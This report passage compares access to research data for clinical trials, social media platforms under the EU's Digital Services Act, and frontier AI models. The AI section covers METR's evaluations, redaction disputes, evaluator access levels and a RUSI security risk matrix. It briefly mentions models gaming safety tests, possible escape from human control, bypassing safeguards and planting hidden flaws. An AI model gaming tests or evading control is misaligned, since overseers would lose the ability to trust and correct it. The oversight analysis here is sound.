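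These findings do not really conflict. A reanalysis that overturns a trial is easier to publish than one that confirms it, and people are more likely to reanalyse a trial they already doubt, so the 35 percent is almost certainly too high for trials in general. The Rennes figures may be biased the other way, because the group could test only the trials it could get, and a sponsor may be readier to share a trial it knows to be sound. Pfizer turned down one of the group's requests for lack of scientific merit, although a journal had already peer-reviewed and accepted the study plan. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97 percent of trialists were willing to share data for a meta-analysis but only 73 percent for a reanalysis.

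The Rennes group also tested only the primary outcomes. Study 329 would have done fairly well on such a test, since its main faults were in how the article chose outcomes and reported harms. Siebert and colleagues did look for changed outcomes and found none in their ten trials, but one article on the antidepressant esketamine presented the result for a lower dose as supportive even though the protocol ruled out a formal test of it. They also found that anonymisation had kept outside researchers from checking an important secondary result in two diabetes trials, because the company had deleted the body weights.

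The group found 88 publications from the three main platforms, and only three were reanalyses. Two covered Study 329 and SMART-AF, and the third suggested that a lung disease trial called TORCH had overestimated the treatment's effect. Three cases are too few to give a meaningful error rate.

Serious mistakes do occur unintentionally. Burgwinkel and colleagues describe a trial of a programme to help people manage chronic lung disease, published in 2018, which reported a significant benefit. Ten months later the journal retracted the article because a coding error had swapped the two groups, and the programme had actually done harm. The trial's own researchers discovered the error when they returned to the data for another analysis. An outsider with the data and code could also have found it, but only by checking them.

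Reanalysing a trial's data takes a lot of work even when the trial's investigators help. Burgwinkel and colleagues had five teams of doctoral students try to reproduce a German trial of chemotherapy for rectal cancer. Preparations began eight months before the teams met for a week in July 2025. The data came without a guide to the variables, many of which had German values, so the organisers had to write one. Most of the teams reproduced the main finding.

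### "Research parasites"

Many of the scientists who run trials had their own objections to sharing. Tudur Smith, Hopkins and colleagues (2015), in *Good practice principles for sharing individual participant data*, surveyed publicly funded trial units in Britain. The units supported sharing in principle, but worried about participants' privacy, misuse of the data by others, the staff time needed to prepare the data, and losing the chance to publish further papers. They preferred a system in which somebody reviews each request.

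In a January 2016 editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Dan Longo and Jeffrey Drazen wrote that some researchers feared the rise of "research parasites", who would use other people's data for their own ends, perhaps even to disprove the original findings. They recommended that anyone reusing data bring a new idea and work with the original investigators as co-authors. Many scientists took offence, since checking other people's findings is a normal part of science. Burgwinkel and colleagues still mention the phrase as a sign of attitudes that discourage reuse.

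The complaint about lost credit has some substance. *Clinical trial data sharing*, a comparison of trials funded by two US health institutes, found that the median time from completing a trial to publishing its main results was 1.8 years at one and 2.4 years at the other. The Institute of Medicine committee wanted sponsors to share the full dataset within 18 months, which would have required more than half of these teams to release their data before their main article appeared. A later deadline would protect them but would also delay anyone who wanted to check a treatment already in use. In practice, few of them faced the problem, because only 26 percent of the trials at one institute and 5 percent at the other had shared their data.

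Working with the original investigators makes sense for many new questions, because they know how staff collected the data, but it is less suitable for checking the original results. According to Oncology News' *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say Stanford researchers*, 32 of the 37 reanalyses in the 2014 review already shared at least one author with the original trial. The swapped groups in the lung disease trial show that insiders can find their own errors, but readers have little reason to trust a system that depends on them to do so.

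Poor reanalysis is a risk, so the platforms usually require a plan, a statistician or both. If the reanalysts also publish their code, as the Study 329 team did, the original team can show where the reanalysis went wrong. Refusing to share data does not protect against mistakes in the original analysis.

### Privacy breaches and other harms

Yale's leaders wrote that their fears about privacy, commercial misuse and false alarms over safety had so far proved unwarranted, and Ross said much the same in 2024. These reports are reassuring but cover a limited number of projects, as Yale had approved only 368 by then. Even if the risk of a breach had been as high as about 0.8 percent for each project, Yale would have had a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Vivli has more than a thousand signed agreements, but its public totals do not include breaches or broken contracts.

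The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every breach. A researcher who tried to identify a patient would be unlikely to report it, and the patient might never know. Secure environments make records harder to copy and give the platform some chance of spotting an attempt. Once researchers have downloaded a file, the owner depends largely on their honesty. So an absence of reported breaches is better evidence of safety for the secure systems than for NCI's downloads, even if neither has had a breach.

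Commercial harm is even harder to detect, because a company can use what it learns from a rival's trial without anyone else knowing. But companies have kept adding trials to Vivli when they could have stopped, which suggests that sharing hasn't harmed them much. This is only indirect evidence, since they choose which trials to list and may hold back the most sensitive ones.

There have been so few reanalyses of any kind that the fear of misleading ones has hardly been tested. The fear of lawsuits has hardly been tested either, at least at Yale, which bans the use of its data in litigation.

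The risk to privacy may be growing. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, judge it very unlikely that an outsider could put a name to a de-identified record. But they also review studies in which AI systems recognised when two records came from the same person, with 75 to 100 percent accuracy for heart traces and 95 to 99 percent for images of the retina. The systems did not learn anyone's name, but someone who had a named scan of the same eye could use the match to identify the person. Trials that share scans or continuous recordings therefore need more protection than the older tables of ages, doses and test results, and the good privacy record so far is weaker evidence that sharing them is safe.

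## Social media: a voluntary broker, then a legal duty

Privacy concerns have blocked few requests for trial data, but they badly damaged the best-known attempt at a similar broker for a technology company. In 2018 Facebook agreed to supply data on the links its users read and shared. Outside academics would choose the research projects, and charitable foundations would fund them. The broker, Social Science One, delivered its main dataset more than a year late and with a serious error. The European Union has since legally required the largest platforms to give researchers data.

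### Academics inside and outside Facebook

On March 17, 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested private information from more than 50 million Facebook profiles. Like Medtronic, Facebook was already in trouble when it volunteered to share data. About three weeks after the news broke, and the day before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify in the Senate, it announced that it would open some of its data to academics studying elections and democracy.

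Two political scientists, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, designed the scheme. King and Persily (2019) wrote in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* that a company's employees and consultants could see all its data but needed its permission to publish, while outside academics could publish freely but did not have the data. They proposed using two groups of academics. A small commission of senior scholars would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook held, and give up the right to publish from that data. Other academics would then apply for particular datasets and publish without Facebook's approval. The commission chose the projects without input from Facebook, after peer review that the Social Science Research Council, a US non-profit, helped to run.

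This design dealt with a weakness of the Medtronic reviews, in which Yale knew only about the data the company disclosed. The commission could ask Facebook's own data scientists what data existed. If Facebook withheld something it had agreed to provide, the commission had a duty to announce this without asking permission.

Facebook did not fund the research either. Eight foundations with very different politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, pooled their money so that no study had a single funder. They contributed $10 million in all, and each project received $50,000, according to Morten and colleagues.

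On paper, Social Science One was more independent than any of the drug industry's brokers. But the academics could decide only which datasets would be useful and ethical to study. Facebook's lawyers still decided what privacy rules allowed, according to a Social Science One progress report.

### Twenty months instead of two

In July 2018 Social Science One announced the first dataset and invited proposals. The table compares what it promised with what researchers received.

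| | Promised, July 2018 | "Light" version, 2019 | Full version, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links covered | Every link shared publicly on Facebook | About 32 million, each shared publicly more than 100 times | 38 million, each shared publicly more than 100 times |
| Period | January 2017 to June 2018 | January 2017 to February 2019 | January 2017 to July 2019 |
| How often people shared each link | Yes | Yes | Yes, with noise added |
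| How many people saw it, and what kind of people | Yes | No | Yes, in totals by age, gender, country and month, with noise added |

King and Persily had expected the work to take about two months, but it took twenty, according to *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, their announcement of the full version. Some of the delay was technical, because Facebook had over two billion active users and preparing the counts of shares and interactions meant processing more than 50 terabytes a day. But King and Persily spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over privacy and waiting for it to build systems that could share data safely.

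The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had taken effect in May 2018. Facebook was also bound by a 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which required it to get users' consent before sharing their data. The company sometimes argued that these rules barred researchers from analysing data about individuals, even after de-identification. King and Persily disagreed, but conceded that Facebook, not they, had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, also raised concerns, publishing a letter claiming that the project complied with neither the regulation nor the settlement.

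King and Persily had planned to protect users by providing only totals for each link, vetting the researchers and auditing every analysis. Facebook wanted a stronger guarantee, and after more than a year of discussion they agreed to use differential privacy, which adds random noise to the numbers, calibrated so that the results hardly change whether or not any one person's data are included. Nobody can work out from the totals what a particular user did. The noise makes little difference to a link that a million people saw, but it can swamp the count for a small group. It can also bias statistical estimates, so King and his colleagues had to develop new methods and software to correct the bias.

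The medical platforms generally alter the data less because they control who can access it. Facebook deliberately reduced the accuracy of the data it gave Social Science One's researchers, even though they had to pass a review and sign a contract.

### The funders leave

Social Science One chose its first grant winners in spring 2019, before Facebook had supplied the promised data. By August, 83 scholars had won approval. On August 27 the Council published a warning from the foundations in Nelson (2019), *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*. The foundations wrote that the scholars had only part of the data they had been led to expect, which made some of the approved research impossible. They recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver the rest by September 30.

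Facebook released another dataset in September, but not the full one, and the foundations decided not to provide further support. The Hewlett Foundation (2019), one of the eight, blamed "technical and legal complexities" and said the project would end that year as planned. John Arnold, another funder, wrote that "little could be learned" from the data, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says*. The Council paid existing grants in full, whether or not the data arrived.

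In December 2019 Social Science One used its right to criticise Facebook. In *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019), its leaders complained that the company had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access" and that the light version had very little scientific value. The full dataset came out two months later, but Facebook was already working on it, so the complaint may not have made much difference.

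Facebook described the same history as a costly success. Writing for the company in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research*, Nayak (2020) said it had spent more than $11 million and assigned over 20 full-time staff, making it the project's largest contributor. Sixty researchers at 30 universities received the data and could publish without the company's approval, apart from a limited check for confidential or personal data. The foundations seem to have paid for the cheaper part of the work. Preparing the data, which only Facebook could do, cost the company more than the foundations had raised for the entire programme.

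### Half of the American users were missing

On September 10, 2021, Facebook told researchers that the American data it had given them mistakenly left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its US users. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that researchers had by then used the data for two years in numerous studies of false and misleading information. Facebook said the data on other countries seemed accurate.

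One team measured the effect on its own work. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) estimated the share of clicks on Facebook links that went to fake news in December 2018. The share was 10 percent in the faulty data and 7 percent in the corrected data, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. This makes it unlikely that the company left those users out to protect its reputation.

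Both figures were still well above the 2.5 percent that the team found in a representative sample from Nielsen, an audience research firm. They were higher because a link needed at least 100 public shares to be included, and people who see a fake story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see a real one. On this measure, the sharing rule distorted the result more than the missing users did. But researchers knew about the rule and could allow for it, while they could not correct for the missing users because nobody had told them about the omission.

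Morten and colleagues argue that basic totals, such as the number of users in each country, would have let researchers see that the numbers did not match. A drug trial's summary results provide this kind of check. If the published trial had 2,000 patients and the shared file has 1,000, anyone can see that patients are missing.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Persily concluded that governments would have to force social media companies to share data. Companies soon restricted or ended other voluntary access, which strengthened his case. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023 and began charging $42,000 a month. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

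The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. These include Facebook, TikTok, X and Google. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get data. For data that are already public, such as posts anyone can read, they apply directly to the platform. For anything else, they must become "vetted researchers". The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) and the Act itself set seven conditions. Applicants must:

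- belong to a research organisation, which can be a civil society group that does scientific research for the public good;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that they need the data and are not asking for too much;
- study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or children, or what platforms do to reduce them;
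- publish the results free of charge.

Researchers do not have to live in the EU. Each member state has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve a request. For most large platforms this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, which adds an initial assessment but cannot approve the request.

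The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data on the researcher's behalf, with a deadline. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. The coordinator rules on the objection within another 15 days.

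The platform therefore cannot refuse because a project lacks merit or competes with its own work, as companies can on Vivli. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the coordinator weighs the platform's claims about secrecy, with help from an outside expert or mediator if necessary, and can end a researcher's access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions. The detailed rules also require platforms to document their data and any changes to it. HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator, lists secure processing environments among the ways platforms can provide access.

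### No approvals in almost eleven months

Researchers could not use the second route until the detailed rules took effect and an application portal opened in late October 2025. By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September none had yet succeeded, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which is Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. By comparison, the panel for GSK's voluntary scheme approved 36 requests in its first year.

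One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. It filed through the Dutch coordinator, and the Irish coordinator refused the application on February 19, 2026, close to the 80-day limit. The application failed five of the seven conditions, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team had not proved that it qualified for vetted status or was independent of commercial interests. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot for this procedure, so less prepared applicants will probably find it even harder.

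The coordinators ask applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval. The security requirements are heavy. A researcher who wants to compare platforms must file a separate application for each, with no shared form like Vivli's.

Researchers also have to request data they have never seen. The platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller called these superficial. The Act also does not define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms have taken advantage of this by interpreting the word to mean anonymised totals they prepared in advance. On that reading, researchers could get something like Social Science One's dataset but little that shows how a platform works.

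The success of an application for public data depends heavily on the platform. In March 2026, Bruns reported that X was rejecting about three quarters of applications while TikTok was approving about three quarters. The applicants may have differed, but probably not enough to explain such a gap under the same legal conditions. Some platforms also asked for information that the Act does not require.

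The European Commission is responsible for enforcement and has so far concentrated on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. It has also accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and opened proceedings against other platforms. It has had no chance to enforce the rules on non-public data because no coordinator has yet sent a platform a request for it.

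### The case for treating social media like medicine

Morten and colleagues, who wrote before the European rules were complete, wanted a similar duty in the United States. They argued that the country had already managed to impose one on another powerful industry, drug companies, with the 2007 law on trial results, and they drew three lessons from it.

They argue that nobody can predict the benefits of opening up data. Researchers who used Twitter to study public debate could not have guessed that the US Geological Survey would use it to detect earthquakes. Access can also help a company's reputation when outsiders confirm its claims. Outsiders confirmed that YouTube had reduced its recommendations of conspiracy videos, although others showed that Facebook was still recommending anti-vaccine groups after saying it had stopped. Article 40 makes little allowance for unpredictable benefits,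 because it covers only research on systemic risks, which would exclude the earthquake project.

Their next lesson is that a law achieves little without institutions to carry it out. An institution has to check the data, explain them, screen researchers and pursue companies that do not comply. It can be a public agency, a university or a non-profit, but it needs secure funding, preferably from the government. Europe's first year supports this, since the coordinators have strong legal powers but researchers are still waiting for their first approval.

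The last lesson is to set different rules for different data. Morten and colleagues divide platform data into three types, based on those in medicine. Summary data, such as the number of posts in each language, threaten neither privacy nor trade secrets, so companies could publish them. Data about individuals should be open only to vetted researchers using secure systems, and some, such as private messages, may have to stay closed even to them. Metadata, which describe how a company produced or filtered its data, range from harmless to commercially sensitive. The details of how a platform targets advertisements are among the most sensitive, since advertising provides most of its income. Companies tend to give all three types the protection that only the riskiest data need. Morten and colleagues make a similar criticism of Europe, where Article 40 reserves much of the low-risk data for vetted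 researchers.

### Their case against company control

Morten and colleagues argue that companies should not control the funding or decide who gets data, which studies are feasible or what researchers may publish. In their view, a law that left companies in charge of selection or funding would do "more harm than good". It would favour well-connected researchers, discourage critical work and relieve the pressure for stronger regulation. Funding that depends on a company can also disappear when the company's priorities change.

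Their best evidence on selection is the Ad Observatory, a project at New York University. From 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the researchers copies of the political ads they saw on Facebook. Laura Edelson, one of the project's leaders, said Facebook's own public library was missing thousands of these ads. In August 2021 Facebook suspended the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its research tools. The company said it was protecting privacy, as its settlement with the FTC required. An FTC official replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research, and that Facebook had not kept its promise to consult the agency.

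Morten and colleagues' objection to company funding fits less well with their own examples. They treat Yale's project as a success, and they point out that it has also received grants from the FDA and another federal agency. But Johnson & Johnson pays for the project's work on its own trials, and Yale has still approved nearly every request. Social Science One had the independence they recommend, with foundations paying for the research and academics choosing it, and it did much worse. Facebook controlled the supply of data, so it could delay and weaken the research even though it didn't choose the projects or pay the researchers. Social Science One is therefore better evidence for a legal duty to supply data than for rules about who pays.

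Morten and colleagues concede that the comparison with medicine is inexact. Trial datasets are far smaller and more standardised than social media datasets. Patients volunteer for a trial after an independently reviewed consent process, while few people regard clicking through a platform's terms as meaningful consent. Social media data can also reveal a person's politics, relationships and travels, which even detailed medical records may not. A drug's benefits are a good reason to protect the incentive to develop it, but many people doubt that better ad targeting deserves the same protection, so the balance between secrecy and access may differ for social media.

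A sharing law is also harder to enforce against platforms than against drug companies. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency already held much of the trial material they began to release. Facebook doesn't need a regulator's approval to launch a feature or change what users see, and no regulator holds a copy of its records. The coordinators have to rely on the platforms' own catalogues to learn what researchers could request.

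## Who can study frontier AI models now, and who decides

Researchers have no equivalent of Article 40 for frontier AI models. The Digital Services Act may eventually give vetted researchers some of OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT, but it was not written to let anyone examine the model underneath. To study a model closely, researchers must use a route that its owner controls or that a government has negotiated. These were the main ones in late 2026:

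| Route | Who chooses the researchers? | Usual access | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes for academics | Mostly the company | Queries, through free credits or accounts | The company, a university or a public agency |
| Restricted models | The company, within limits set by the US government | Queries to a model with fewer safeguards | The approved organisation |
| Outside evaluators | The company | Queries, often before release, and sometimes internal data | Varies, but donors fund the best-known evaluator |
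| State institutes | The government, by agreement with the company | Tests before or after release | Taxpayers |

### Credits and accounts for academics

Several AI companies give academics free or cheap use of their models. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of 15 such schemes as they stood on September 19, 2026. Ten met her criteria, which included being open to academics and still taking applications. OpenAI ran two and Anthropic four. The others were a US government programme that allocates computing time, two university schemes and one run by a group of institutions in Connecticut.

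| What the public terms show | Programmes, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Say who is eligible | 9 |
| Admit only certain types of institution | 5 |
| Do not say how long access lasts | 6 |
| Report no measure of use or results | 7 |
| Do not say who is liable for how the access is used | 5 to 7 |
| Show no clear path from the award to the intended use | 8 to 9 |

Most of these programmes give researchers credits to spend on queries or computing time, or user accounts called "seats". Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. This kind of access suits a chemist who wants a model's help with an experiment, but it is much less useful for studying why the model behaves as it does, which usually takes deep access. Lavinda did not record how deep each programme's access goes or what its terms allow researchers to publish.

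The number of awards is also a poor measure of how much research follows. Outsiders can use the medical platforms' figures to see how many approved projects had produced a paper, but seven of the ten AI programmes report nothing that would allow a similar check.

### The authorization gap

A researcher who wins an award cannot always use it. Lavinda calls this the "authorization gap". The company decides who gets an account, the researcher's university decides whether its staff and students may use the account and with what data, and neither can see the whole process.

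Lavinda ran into this problem after receiving a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team at a US university. The university's policy told staff to contact its technology office before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data, and received an automatic ticket. The university had not answered after 18 days, or by the time she published. The company could count the workspace as awarded and the university could count the request as received, although the team had no permission to begin. Similarly, many of the projects that ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com approved early on had not received data.

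The study is small. Its second part covers a single request that Lavinda made at one university, and 18 days is not long for a university contract. For the first part, Lavinda had AI models classify the programmes' terms twice. The results matched fully on which programmes restricted the type of institution and how long access lasted, but for only five of the ten programmes on whether a researcher could use an award without further action by the university. The "8 to 9" in the table therefore includes programmes whose terms were merely unclear.

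Lavinda expected to find many hidden conditions for admission but reported finding only three, which makes the rest of what she says more credible. She suggests that programmes publish the share of awards that researchers use, how long researchers take to start, and whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days. These figures would be easy to collect, since the company can already see when an account is active.

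### Models for approved organisations

Some companies consider certain models too dangerous to offer to everyone. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, is the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

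The arrangement began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Most were large technology, cloud, cybersecurity and financial firms. In June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). That month it released the first public model of this class, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough to release one (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). The public model's filters sometimes blocked harmless requests, though Anthropic expected them to act in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

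Anthropic chose partners that had important systems to defend. This makes sense for distributing a tool that can find security flaws, but it is a poor way to choose people to examine the tool. Partners look for weaknesses in software, not in Anthropic's claims about its model, and publishing research on Mythos is not the purpose of the scheme. Approved users also get a less restricted model, but they may not see more of its internal workings.

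Users pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5, the predecessor of 5.2. At that price, an experiment that generated 100 million tokens would cost $5,000 for the output alone. A funded laboratory could afford that, but a volunteer probably could not.

OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers before letting them use more permissive models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the scheme does not cover other kinds of testing.

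The government can also cut off access that a company has approved. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used its powers over exports to order the company to suspend all access to both (EAIWorld's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*). Access returned on July 1. A research project that depended on either model would have stopped for more than two weeks, through no fault of the researchers or the company.

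### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators see more than academics or customers do. The best known is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access to models and free tokens from AI companies, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

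In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial run of a broader kind of assessment. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the text a model produces while working through a problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it points out, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

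Anthropic then invited METR to investigate how much AI was speeding up its own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

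Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

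A drug company has to justify its redactions to the European Medicines Agency, which can reject them. Anthropic made the final decision itself.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy deserves more weight than most drug companies' reasons. When a rival learns from a drug company's trial report, the main loser is the company. If Anthropic's methods helped other developers move faster, everyone might have less time to make the technology safe. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding almost any good evidence about how AI speeds up AI research, which was the subject of the investigation.

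Another team might also have read the evidence differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Even the published estimate depends on the method. The central estimate was that test scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny. Only one team received this evidence, whereas two received the Infuse data. Yet the resulting assessment led many people to expect faster progress, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

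### What evaluators may publish

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic changed during 2026. For a review published on October 20, Anthropic could redact any part or veto the whole review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report on the risks of its models. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced a new policy on evaluators, and they expected later projects to have different terms.

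Under the new policy, announced on October 15, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. They should be experts, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to other evaluators.

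METR was able to publish its disagreement with the company despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it is less independent in another respect, because it cannot do this kind of work without an invitation from one of the few companies that own nearly all the models worth evaluating. Yale depends on Johnson & Johnson in a similar way, but it has given hundreds of other teams access to the data, whereas Anthropic gives access only to a few organisations it selects.

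Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that trusted evaluators are no substitute for public evidence. An auditor can verify a claim if everyone agrees how to measure it, but there is no agreed way yet to measure whether an advanced AI system might try to escape human control. Companies' scores on safety tests may only show that the companies have trained their models to do well on those tests. In her view, people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on the private judgement of a few experts. This is a persuasive argument for publishing as much as possible. Some evidence, such as instructions for getting round a model's safeguards, would still have to stay private, and having a good evaluator check it is better than having no evaluator at all.

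### How much access an evaluation needs

METR's stay at Anthropic was unusually long. Evaluators more often get a few days with a model shortly before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed a common way to describe what they receive. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time. They then combine the first two into three levels:

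| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Sending queries and reading outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also some internal values, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Substantial | A model that is much more capable than the last |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full view of internal values, and control over how fine-tuning changes the model | Comprehensive | A very large advance, or a release that depends on the results |

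An evaluator with black-box access may get more than an ordinary customer does, such as a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or one with its safety filters switched off. This helps show whether a model that failed a dangerous task was unable to do it or refused to try. But no evaluator can try every input, so dangerous abilities may stay hidden. Fine-tuning the model and inspecting its internal workings can reveal some of them.

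How much information a company discloses also matters. With minimal disclosure, it might state only whether its own tests agree with the evaluator's. OpenAI once assured METR, for example, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With comprehensive disclosure, the evaluator would receive the full internal reports and transcripts. The difference resembles the one between a drug trial's headline result and its clinical study report.

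Outside evaluators often lack time more than anything else. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators who have one to three weeks can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Longer evaluations cause delay, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a version the evaluators didn't test.

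People do not yet use these levels consistently. Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but place it in the second level. A company and an evaluator could therefore agree on "AL1" access and mean different things.

### RUSI's matrix of risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published Hurel and colleagues' report in May 2026. It draws on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google supported the project, although the report states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

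Its main product is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access adds to each kind of security risk. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix gives none:

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
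| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Results of safety tests | – | Low | Medium | High |

The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, because someone could remove the model's safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Queries and test results carry the least risk, though queries can still help someone copy a model by training another one on its answers.

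The ratings are the experts' judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Many of the incidents they cite did not involve outside evaluators. But in one of them, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody then put the complete files on a public file-sharing network. The case supports keeping a model on its owner's computers, much as the medical platforms keep patient records in a secure environment. It is weaker evidence against letting researchers work on those computers.

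Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

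For each risk, Hurel and colleagues list precautions, such as passwords that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator does, and contracts that require prompt notice of a breach. The medical platforms use many of the same precautions. The report also recommends legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

The matrix is useful to a company deciding how to grant access safely, but less useful for deciding whether to grant it, because it rates only the risks of letting outsiders in. It leaves out the dangers that a company may miss if it keeps them out. The high risk rating for queries should also be read with some caution, since ordinary customers can already query most of these models. An evaluator adds little to that risk unless the company has switched off the safeguards.

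### Government tests, promises and duties

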